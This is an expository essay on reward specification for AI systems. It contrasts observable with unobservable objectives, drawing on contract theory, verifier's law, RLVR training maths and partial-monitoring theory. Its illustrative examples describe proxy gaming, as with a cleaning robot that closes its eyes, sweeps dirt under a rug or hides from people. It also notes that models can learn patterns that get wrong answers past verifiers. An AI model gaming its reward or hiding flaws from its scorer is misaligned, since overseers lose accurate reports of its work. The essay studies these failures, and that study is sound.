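# Observable and Unobservable Objectives in Specifying Rewards and Goals for AI Systems

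## What makes an objective observable

To train an AI system, its designers have to turn what they want into something a training procedure can use, which in practice is nearly always a number. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving scores, this number is called the reward. Some aims are easy to convert into a number. For example, a program can run a piece of code against fifty tests and count the passes. Other aims are harder to convert because whatever computes the score cannot observe the fact that matters. The test count doesn't show whether the code is correct on untested inputs. Similarly, a reader of a chatbot's financial advice often cannot tell from the text alone whether the advice was honest.

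An *observable objective* is one whose value the scorer can compute from what it sees. An *unobservable objective* depends on facts the scorer does not see and must infer. Machine learning researchers and economists have both worked on this distinction, in somewhat different terms.

### A robot that cleans an office

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates several kinds of machine learning accident with a fictional robot whose job is to clean up messes in an office. The robot is also a useful example for defining the basic terms.

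The *state* is everything true of the office at a given moment, whether or not anyone sees it, including the coffee drying under a desk. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches a given observer, such as the image from the robot's camera. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) describes the standard loop, in which the agent receives an observation and a reward at each time step and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state that depends only on the present state and that action. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

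Under *partial observability*, different states can produce the same observation. For example, a spotless floor and a floor with a stain hidden behind a filing cabinet produce the same camera image. The number of messes is a *latent variable*, a quantity inferred from observations rather than observed directly.

The designers' *intended goal* is a clean office. The *training signal* is the number that scores the robot's behaviour, and it has to come from some measurement. If the designers reward the robot for not seeing any messes, it can collect full reward by closing its eyes, as Amodei and colleagues point out. The number of messes seen is a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. Closing its eyes is *proxy gaming*, which improves the proxy without achieving the goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, gives the agent a reward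 function it can observe and uses a separate, hidden performance function to measure what the designers care about. Hadfield-Menell (2021) notes in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that because the true goal is unobserved, a system that exploits the gap between it and the specified goal cannot see that gap.

The standard model of partial observability hides this difficulty. The agent sees only observations but receives a reward that depends on the true state, so whatever computes the reward must have access to that state, including what is behind the filing cabinet. That is a fair assumption in a video game, where the game program holds the entire state in memory, but an office has no such program.

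In theory there is a way out. Amodei and colleagues note that a reward written purely in terms of actions and observations, and equivalent to the true objective, always exists. The construction uses a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state and changes with each new observation. In Ahilan's notation the update is

b′(s′) = η · Ω(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, P gives the chance that action a leads from s to s′, Ω gives the chance of observation o′ in the new state, and η rescales the results so that they sum to one.

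An invented example shows why this blocks the closed-eyes trick. Suppose the office is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and the camera detects a mess four times in five and never raises a false alarm. If the robot looks and sees nothing, the probability of dirt falls from 1/2 to 1/6. If it switches the camera off, a blank image is equally likely in either state, so the probability stays at 1/2. Under a reward for "no mess seen", the robot earns the reward every time with the camera off, but only 60 per cent of the time with it on. If the reward is instead the probability that the office is clean, it is 1/2 with the camera off, and the robot can raise it on average only by cleaning. This works because the belief update takes account of what the robot did as well as what it saw.

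For a real office, however, someone has to supply the correct P and Ω. Ahilan calls exact belief tracking computationally intractable for any reasonably sized problem, and Amodei and colleagues describe the equivalent reward as often prohibitively hard to use because it involves complicated long-term dependencies. Designers can therefore write down an unobserved goal in principle, but doing so is rarely practical.

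### Observable to whom, when, and at what cost

Calling an objective observable leaves three things open.

Whether an objective is observable depends partly on who is observing. The agent, the *evaluator* (the person or model whose judgement supplies the training signal) and the scoring program may all see different parts of the state. A cleaning robot's camera may pick up a stain that an office manager misses from the doorway, while the manager can smell spilled milk that the camera cannot detect. A program that counts dark pixels in a photograph of the floor has less information than either. Amodei and colleagues imagine misbehaviours that affect different observers. A robot that covers a mess with material it cannot see through defeats its own sensor, while a robot that hides when people are around stops them from telling it about new messes. The training signal depends on what reaches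 the scorer, but the agent's own view matters too, since a robot that cannot tell clean from dirty cannot learn to act on the difference, however accurate the score.

Timing also affects whether an objective is observable. The operator of a news feed can record a click at once but must wait three years to learn whether the reader is still glad of the service then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, mention research suggesting that a social network that optimizes click rates may damage long-term engagement. Sometimes a fact would be easy to measure, but people learn only later that it matters. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that signs a long contract with the coal mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities, and the parties learn only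 ten years later that ash content is the one that matters. By then the mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal.

Some objectives can be observed occasionally but take too long to observe for every training example. For the office-cleaning example, Amodei and colleagues suggest measuring how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result in detail. Someone could do this for one afternoon's cleaning but not for every example, so designers use quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues propose giving the agent the score from the detailed inspection on a small fraction of episodes and letting it learn which easily observed signs predict that score. They argue that this would discourage hiding a mess under the rug, because hiding it breaks the link between the user's reaction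 and the real reward, but this assumes that the detailed inspection includes looking under the rug.

Unless a source specifies otherwise, a useful default is to call an objective observable only if whatever computes the training signal can observe it at the moment of scoring, using few enough resources to repeat the observation for every example.

### Concrete and observable are different properties

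"Concrete" and "observable" describe different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. An objective is concrete if everyone who had all the facts would agree on whether the system had met it, and abstract if they would still have to exercise judgement. It is observable if the scorer has those facts, so an objective can have either property without the other.

| | The scorer sees it | The scorer does not see it |
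|---|---|---|
| **Concrete** | Tests passed by a program | Diamonds in a sealed vault |
| **Abstract** | A user's rating, which is itself visible but reports on something abstract | A user's long-term wellbeing |

Whether an output passes its tests is easy to observe because a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects outputs, can check it in seconds. The diamonds' presence in the vault is just as concrete a fact, but while the vault is sealed, the owner has to rely on indirect evidence such as a camera feed. A photograph taped over the lens could produce the same feed as the real diamonds.

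The user's rating does not fit neatly in its cell. Four stars out of five is a clear, recorded fact, but the helpfulness it is meant to report is neither clear nor recorded, and the rating does not reflect anything the user failed to notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on reports of this type, because its training signal is a model fitted to people's comparisons of different behaviours. Wellbeing is hard to define as well as hard to observe, so even an observer who followed the user for twenty years would still have to decide what counts as a life going well.

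The two properties should be kept apart because they call for different fixes: a better sensor for the diamonds and a better definition for wellbeing. Neither fix helps with the other problem. Amodei and colleagues likewise list "partially observed goals" and "abstract rewards" as separate sources of trouble. They worry that designers may need a learned model, such as a neural network, to recognise abstract concepts, and that adversarial inputs can fool such models. The clean office example involves both problems. The stain behind the cabinet is hidden from view, while deciding whether a pile of papers on someone's desk is a mess takes judgement that a camera can't supply.

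### What a court can verify

Economists studied a version of this problem when they asked how one person (the principal) can get another (the agent) to do what the principal wants. Ideally, the two would sign a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's payment for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a reward function as this kind of contract and argue that it falls short of the ideal for many of the same reasons real contracts do. Contract writers fail to foresee some circumstances and find others too costly to draft for. Some terms are also *non-contractible* because they depend on facts that the parties cannot observe, or that the parties can observe but an enforcer cannot verify at reasonable cost.

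In contract theory, a fact is *observable* if the parties know it, and *verifiable* if they can also establish it before a court. After years of dealing with each other, the plant's owner and the mine's manager may both know quite accurately what it costs the mine to supply low-ash coal. Hart observes that a payment tied to this cost would be possible if the cost were verifiable, but at first seems impossible if it is "merely observable". A judge who has only the parties' conflicting testimony cannot rely on what they both know.

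A training signal is in much the same position as the judge. The training procedure adjusts the policy according to a number that depends only on what reached the scorer. Suppose the robot sweeps dirt under the rug while its camera records the sweeping and the designer watches. If the scoring program receives only a photograph of the floor taken afterwards, the robot gets full marks and training reinforces the sweeping, even though both parties knew about it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the parallel slightly differently, matching non-contractible terms with rewards that engineers cannot implement because the learning problem is unsolved. The comparison with a court is closer for questions of observability because it concerns which facts reach the scorer.

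Gaps in a training signal are, if anything, a worse problem than gaps in a contract, because courts and customs fill a contract's gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room. When a vase is in the way, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she can expect to pay for the breakage, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only by the same rule will ignore the vase. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need a well-chosen reward for every possible pair of input and output. Specifying all of these rewards is infeasible in practice.

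*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) raises a serious objection to all this from within economics. It argues that parties who both learn the facts can write a contract that gets them to reveal those facts, provided that they can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. (The result survives renegotiation if the parties are risk averse.) Hart shows how this would work for the coal mine. The manager announces her cost, and her payment rises with the figure she announces, so she is tempted to exaggerate. Suppose her true cost is 60 and she announces 100. The plant may challenge her and claim that the cost is 60. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to sell at 80, halfway between the two claims. A manager whose cost really was 100 would refuse to sell at a loss, so if she accepts, she reveals that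 she lied, and the plant collects the fine from the third party. If she refuses, the plant must itself pay a fine for challenging wrongly. With rational players, the only equilibrium is that the manager tells the truth, so her payment can be tied to her cost after all.

Hart replied that, eighteen years after the paper appeared, he knew of no real contract with such a mechanism, and he concluded that contracting parties are not fully rational. This is evidence about how people and firms behave, and it leaves the mechanism's logic intact. For AI training, the mechanism's assumptions are a more important limit. It can reveal a fact to a court when other people know it, so it might in principle help where an evaluator knows something that the scoring program misses. But it requires a challenger who knows the truth. If only the robot knows what is under the rug, nobody can challenge it.

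### Three claims

Three claims about AI training build on these distinctions, and each needs evidence of its own.

*Observable objectives are easier to train on.* A model should learn more from a score that is immediate, easy to obtain and available for every attempt than from one that arrives late or has to be guessed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier supplies the training signal, is based on this expectation.

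*Partial observability breaks goal specification.* When the agent or the evaluator sees only part of the world, a reward defined on what they see can score hiding a mess as highly as removing it. The belief-state construction counts against the strongest version of this claim, since it shows that an equivalent reward exists in theory. How much of that theory designers can use is still disputed, particularly when the evaluator is wrong about what it cannot see.

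Concrete objectives have their own ways of failing. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot usually does better when it uses more bleach. The designer therefore rewards bleach consumption, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. The designer can observe and precisely measure how much bleach the robot uses, but pouring it away doesn't make the office any cleaner.

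## Why checkable objectives are easier to train on

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify a solution. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. This *verifier's law*, as he calls it, is a popular formulation of the expectation that observable objectives are easier to train on, though it is closer to a rule of thumb, since Wei gives no scale for measuring ease of training or ease of verification. His list of five conditions that make a task verifiable is more useful, because each condition supplies something that training needs.

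### Wei's five conditions

Wei begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidate numbers, but checking a completed grid takes moments. Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and testing a diet of bison and broccoli takes years, although proposing it takes only a sentence.

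Wei's condition of *objective truth* holds when everyone agrees on which solutions are good. Where people disagree, the same answer earns different scores from different judges, and training pushes the model both toward and away from that answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be right every time in such cases, because the correct verdict depends on more than the question and the answer. Objective truth makes an objective concrete. Wei's other conditions concern how well and how easily the scorer can observe whether the system has met the objective.

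Checking is *fast* if it takes a few seconds per solution, and *at scale* if it handles many solutions at once. Both determine how many corrections a model can receive. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition maths in 60 rounds of 1,024 answers each. A program scored all 61,440 answers during the 2.6-hour run. A person spending one minute on each answer would need 1,024 hours, about half a working year.

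*Low noise* means that the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely. If it doesn't, some of the corrections point the wrong way.

Finally, a *graded* reward (Wei says "continuous") lets the scorer rank several solutions to the same problem. If one program passes 40 of 50 tests and another passes 10, a graded score ranks the first higher though neither is perfect, while an all-or-nothing score gives both zero. Wei concedes that most benchmarks aren't graded this way, and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples as a substitute.

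He explains the law as a whole by saying that these conditions maximise learning. Training is a long series of small adjustments to a model's internal weights, and under the five conditions a developer can make many adjustments and base each one on a lot of information.

People can also make a task more checkable by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for maths problems or a test suite for code. Anyone with the answer key to a maths competition can mark an entry, but *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that marking a bare answer without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the marker needs the derivation. So when people call maths a checkable domain, they often mean that somebody has already solved the training problems.

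Wei's law applies only to the part of an objective that the check covers. He writes that a team of engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. A layperson can tell whether photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

Wei's favourite success is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a single problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Only the solution matters here, so the system doesn't need to learn anything that applies elsewhere. But developers who train a language model have answers only for the training problems, and they hope the skill carries over to problems whose answers nobody knows.

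### How RLVR turns a verdict into learning

According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes its name from Tülu 3, a published training recipe. The approach became popular with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that its Chinese developers described in *Nature* in 2025. They combined automatic checks with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of this training into four steps.

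1. The model produces several answers to the same problem. Its answers differ because it chooses each word partly at random.
2. The verifier scores each answer, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers with positive advantages become more probable and answers with negative advantages become less so.

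The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weights, written θ, then change by

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

G is the number of answers in the group, and η sets the step size. Moving the weights in the direction of the last factor makes answer yᵢ to problem x more probable. The advantage determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

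Suppose the model produces eight answers and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing answer has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two passes together have the same total weight as the six failures. If seven of the eight had passed, each pass would have an advantage of about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65. The rarer outcome gets the larger weight per answer.

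If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct, and one variant of GRPO discards them. How often they occur depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred, all eight of its answers will fail about 92 per cent of the time. If it solves the problem half the time, fewer than one group in a hundred will be all passes or all failures.

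A pass-or-fail check can't teach a model to solve a problem that it never solves during training. Rad and colleagues show that in their mathematical model of GRPO, an approach that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so training can strengthen kinds of reasoning the model already produces occasionally but can't create new ones. This limits verifier's law, which excludes such problems only through Wei's condition that a task be "possible to solve." Anyone can check the factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but that check won't teach factoring to a model that never produces a right answer. A graded reward would help with some such problems because it scores a near miss above a hopeless attempt.

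The method also gives the whole answer a single score. If a model makes two errors that cancel out and reaches the right number, the verifier accepts the answer and training reinforces every step, including the errors.

### What a mistaken verifier costs

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that it fails a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a. The expected gap between them is

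(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

The gap is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss, which gives no information about which answers are right. If a and b add up to more than 1, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

Suppose a verifier used in GRPO passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and fails 20 per cent of right ones, so the gap in pass rates is 0.7. Suppose again that a quarter of the model's answers are right. With perfect verdicts, right answers have an average advantage of +1.73 and wrong answers −0.58, a difference of 2.31. With the noisy verifier, 27.5 per cent of answers pass, the standard deviation is about 0.447, and the difference falls to 0.7/0.447, or 1.57. On average, training still pushes the model towards right answers, but only about two-thirds as strongly.

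This is why random errors mainly slow learning. An error is random if it depends on nothing about the answer except whether the answer is right. The wrong answers that pass by luck then have no feature in common for training to reinforce, so over many groups the mistaken rewards largely cancel out, while right answers keep their edge. Rad and colleagues express this in an equation for p, the probability that the model gives a wrong answer:

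dp/dt = −η · ((1 − a − b)/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as a + b is below 1, p keeps falling towards zero however noisy the verifier is, and noise changes only how long that takes. Rad and colleagues summarise the result as "rate, not fate". They tested it by corrupting the verdicts while they trained a small model to write Python, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of 1 − a − b, as predicted.

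Developers stop training at some point, so slower learning often means less learning. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in the same experiment reached 20.8 with clean rewards. With a gap of 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, a difference that the gap alone doesn't explain. Other studies in their survey had mixed results. One reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from about 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, compared with 76 per cent with clean rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, although the resulting gap of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

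The error rates of real verifiers suggest that answers become gradually harder to check outside maths. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and passed no wrong ones, a gap of 0.90 between its pass rates for right and wrong answers. A language model judging the same problems rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and passed 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 0.50. Rule-based checkers recognise around nine in ten correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58 per cent on general-science questions, where the same fact can be worded in many ways. These figures also understate the problem, because verifiers' errors tend to follow patterns, and a model can learn to produce whatever pattern gets wrong answers passed.

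### Is checking easier than doing?

Verifier's law matters more if many tasks are, like sudoku, easier to check than to solve. Computer scientists formalize this asymmetry with a class of problems called NP, in which anyone given a suitable certificate, such as the completed grid, can confirm a solution quickly. For many of these problems, nobody knows a fast way to find the solution. But many ordinary tasks are not in NP, and some alignment researchers deny that verification is easier than generation in general.

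Their main example comes from the theory of computation. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it will halt. A more everyday example is multiplying two large primes. The result has exactly two prime factors, but someone who receives only the product has no practical way to confirm this. Verification is hard in these cases because the verifier has to handle any input, including one designed to fool it.

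Opponents reply that people who delegate work rarely face that problem, because they can reject work that is hard to check and ask for something easier. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and receives one barely over six inches doesn't need a better ruler, since he can ask for a taller pile. Someone who asks for a program that halts can likewise send back one if he can't tell whether it does. In software security, finding a flaw in a large program may take weeks, but confirming a reported flaw is usually quick, so a second AI system could do the searching.

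Sceptics answer that confirming one flaw doesn't show that no others remain, and that nobody sends back work that looks fine. They add that the shortage of known counterexamples proves little, because a good counterexample would be a flaw that people can't confirm even when someone points it out, and such flaws would mostly escape notice.

Rejecting every unclear answer raises the false-negative rate but lowers the false-positive rate. This tradeoff is worthwhile for training if the model sometimes gives answers that are clearly right. It doesn't prevent the verifier from accepting wrong answers that look clearly right, and how common those are depends on what the verifier sees. A completed sudoku grid contains all the information relevant to its correctness, but a page of financial advice doesn't.

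Experiments with language models as verifiers also find that the asymmetry between solving and checking varies by task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how accurately models solve problems with how accurately they judge solutions. The advantage of judging over solving is greater for sudoku, logic puzzles and some competition and school maths. For other tasks, such as recalling facts like a country's capital, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

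### Has progress followed checkability?

Mathematics is the best example of verifier's law. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest section. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13 per cent) in a single run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a later model, reports that model's score as 98 per cent.

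Automated research shows a similar pattern. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out parts of the scientific process, and finds that the clearest successes since the arrival of large language models combine a generator with an automatic verifier. FunSearch, for example, made mathematical advances by running each program a language model proposed and scoring the result.

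However, both kinds of evidence are subject to selection bias. Clear successes are harder to identify without a verifier, so a survey will find fewer of them in fields that lack one, regardless of what the systems can do there. Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them, but he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, which found broadly similar rates of progress across nine domains. Since all nine domains have benchmarks, these measurements can't show how fast AI improves at tasks that nobody can score.

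In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a task without a verifier. They obtained two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power, and asked it for a publishable paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

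Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and were comparing them with their own approach. The agents' response to feedback is the detail that fits verifier's law least well. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. So the agents had a fairly accurate judge while they worked, and mostly responded by adding caveats. That doesn't refute the law, which is about training, and these models may never have been trained against such a judge, but it does mean that adding a good critic to a finished system isn't enough.

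The contrast between FrontierMath and these research projects has at least three other possible explanations.

One is training data. Outside researchers usually can't see what a model was trained on before reinforcement learning began, and *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to attribute later gains to a particular set of reinforcement learning problems. It can be just as hard to say how much the verifier contributed. In one case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have a gap of zero and should teach nothing. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the same model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of MATH-500, while a Llama model could do so for under 4 per cent. Researchers still disagree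 about the cause, but part of the verifier's apparent benefit probably came from the model's earlier training data. FrontierMath has a milder version of the problem, because OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

Task length and novelty may matter too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reports that coding agents resolve 65 to 75 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are mostly routine and take a person under an hour. They resolve only 19 to 21 per cent in SWE-EVO, where the tasks are more novel and involve many files. Test suites score both benchmarks, so a lack of verifiers can't explain the drop. The research questions that Kirgis and colleagues used had taken their authors months, and an agent might have struggled with such long projects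 even if a program could have graded them.

Developers have also put more effort into checkable tasks. *Veritas* (2026) observes that most tasks from real-world use arrive without a verifier and can't enter an automated improvement loop until someone writes one, which is slow and expensive. Even experts often write bad verifiers. When 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, they flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that could reject valid solutions. Companies spend money on checkable tasks partly because training on them works, so effort isn't entirely a rival explanation. But the results might have been different if customers had wanted poetry as much as code.

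### Training experiments that separate the causes

The shortage of verifiers would matter much less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else. Tests of this from 2026 had mixed results. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) constructs a case in which transfer fails even between tasks that a program can check. RLVR teaches the model correct reasoning strategies for its training problems, but the strategies change and fail when the problems shift.

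The experiment by Yin and colleagues bears most directly on verifier's law because it varied the reward and the training problems separately, while keeping the base model, the algorithm and the number of problems the same. Some runs used maths problems and others used open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a rule-based verifier, which compared the final answer with an answer key, or from a *reward model* of the kind used in RLHF, which scored the whole response without a key. The table gives percentage scores for a four-billion-parameter model. MATH-500 and AIME test maths, and HumanEval tests coding. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another language model judges the quality of open-ended answers.

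| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths with a verifier greatly improved open-ended answers, but they were still much worse than those of the model trained on chat. More checkable data didn't close the gap. A separate model, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many problems from several fields, scored about the same as the maths-trained model on both open-ended tests.

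The bottom row fits poorly with verifier's law. A model trained only on chat requests, without any answer key, nearly matched the model trained with a verifier on maths and code. The verifier-trained model was clearly ahead only on AIME, the hardest maths test, and on a second coding test, MBPP (61.1 against 56.4 per cent). Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode something about correctness. In their data, most of the gain in maths and coding also came within the first thousand chat requests, which would make sense if training was mainly drawing out abilities the base model already had. In that case, almost any sensible reward might work for problems of this difficulty, and a true verifier would matter more for harder ones.

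A reward model also meets several of Wei's conditions. It is fast, it can score thousands of answers at once and its scores are graded, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good answer. The experiment therefore suggests that training needs a score that is easy to compute and right often enough, and that an answer key is only one way to get one. People still had to write the answer key and collect the human preferences behind the reward model, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that preferences from non-experts can't certify expert quality.

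Yin and colleagues studied small models, mostly with four and eight billion parameters, and single replies rather than long projects, so their results may not hold for the largest systems. The open-ended scores are also a problem because a language model assigned them. When the researchers replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's lead over the verifier-trained model on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31 points to 13.

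## What can be learned when the reward is not seen

In many settings, some attempts receive no score, unlike in the training runs of the previous section, where every attempt was scored and the main worry was how often the score was wrong. A homeowner who is out can't tell a cleaning robot that it has just made a mess, and a bank rarely finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Several formal results show when a learner can still find the best behaviour in such settings, and how much reward it loses while learning.

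### The price of finding out

The simplest setting is a repeated game called *partial monitoring*. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action and the world produces an outcome. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) defines a finite game by two functions of the action and the outcome, one giving the learner's loss and the other giving the signal it receives. The learner knows both functions but sees only the signal, which may reveal little about the loss.

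The learner's *regret* is its total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. *Minimax regret* is the regret of the best possible learner in the worst case. If minimax regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best action. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner may keep choosing worse actions forever.

A hypothetical product inspector illustrates how the signals affect regret. Shipping a defective item loses 1 and shipping a good one loses nothing, but the inspector never learns whether a shipped item was defective. Opening an item reveals whether it is defective and loses 0.3 either way. Inspecting everything is therefore better than shipping everything if more than 30 per cent of items are defective, and worse if fewer are.

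Suppose the defect rate differs from 30 per cent by a small gap Δ. The inspector needs roughly 1/Δ² inspections to tell whether the rate is above or below 30 per cent. If shipping is better, each inspection wastes only Δ, so the total waste is about 1/Δ. An inspector who guesses without inspecting, and guesses wrong, loses ΔT. The worst gap is 1/√T, where these two losses are equal and the regret is about √T.

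Now suppose the inspector must ship or scrap each item, scrapping a good item loses 1, and the only test destroys the item and always loses 1. The better of shipping and scrapping loses at most 1/2 per item on average, so each test loses at least 1/2 more than that choice, however small the gap Δ is. The total extra loss from testing is now about 1/Δ². This equals ΔT when the gap is about T^(−1/3), which gives a regret of about T^(2/3).

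Without any test, the inspector can learn nothing. If every item is good in one factory and defective in another, any item the inspector ships is a mistake in the second, and any item it scraps is a mistake in the first. Since it can't distinguish the two factories, it acts the same way in both, and its losses across the two add up to T. It therefore loses at least T/2 in one of them, where the right action would have lost nothing.

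*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) named the four possible classes of game. The last column of the table omits constant factors.

| Class | Growth of regret | How the learner can compare actions | Regret after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | It doesn't need to, because one action is always best | 0 |
| Easy | √T | By playing the actions in contention | 1,000 |
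| Hard | T^(2/3) | Only by also playing clearly worse actions | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | T | It can't | 1,000,000 |

*Local observability* separates easy games from hard ones, and hopeless games are those that lack *global observability*. According to *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023), a 2014 classification by Bartók and colleagues was nearly complete but left out "degenerate" games, such as those with duplicate actions. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) then proved that every finite game belongs to one of the four classes. So no finite game has a minimax regret that grows like T^(3/4), for example. If the learner can compare the actions at all, even if it must take poor actions to do so, its regret grows no faster than T^(2/3).

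### A reward that is blank

In partial monitoring, the learner's action in one round doesn't affect its situation in the next, but a robot's actions do, and they may also affect whether anyone is watching. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends partial monitoring to agents that act over time. In a monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, the agent sees the state but sometimes not the reward, whereas in the standard model of partial observability it sees the reward but not the full state.

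It does this by adding a *monitor*, a separate process with its own states, actions and rewards. For a household robot, the monitor's state might be whether the owner is home, its actions might include asking for feedback, and its reward might be a small fee for each request. At every step the environment generates a true reward r, and the agent sees

r̂ = M(r, monitor state, monitor action)

where r̂ is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable". The agent's goal is still to maximise the sum of true rewards and monitor rewards, including the ones it doesn't see. Because the monitor changes only what the agent sees, spilling water on the floor is just as bad when the owner is out.

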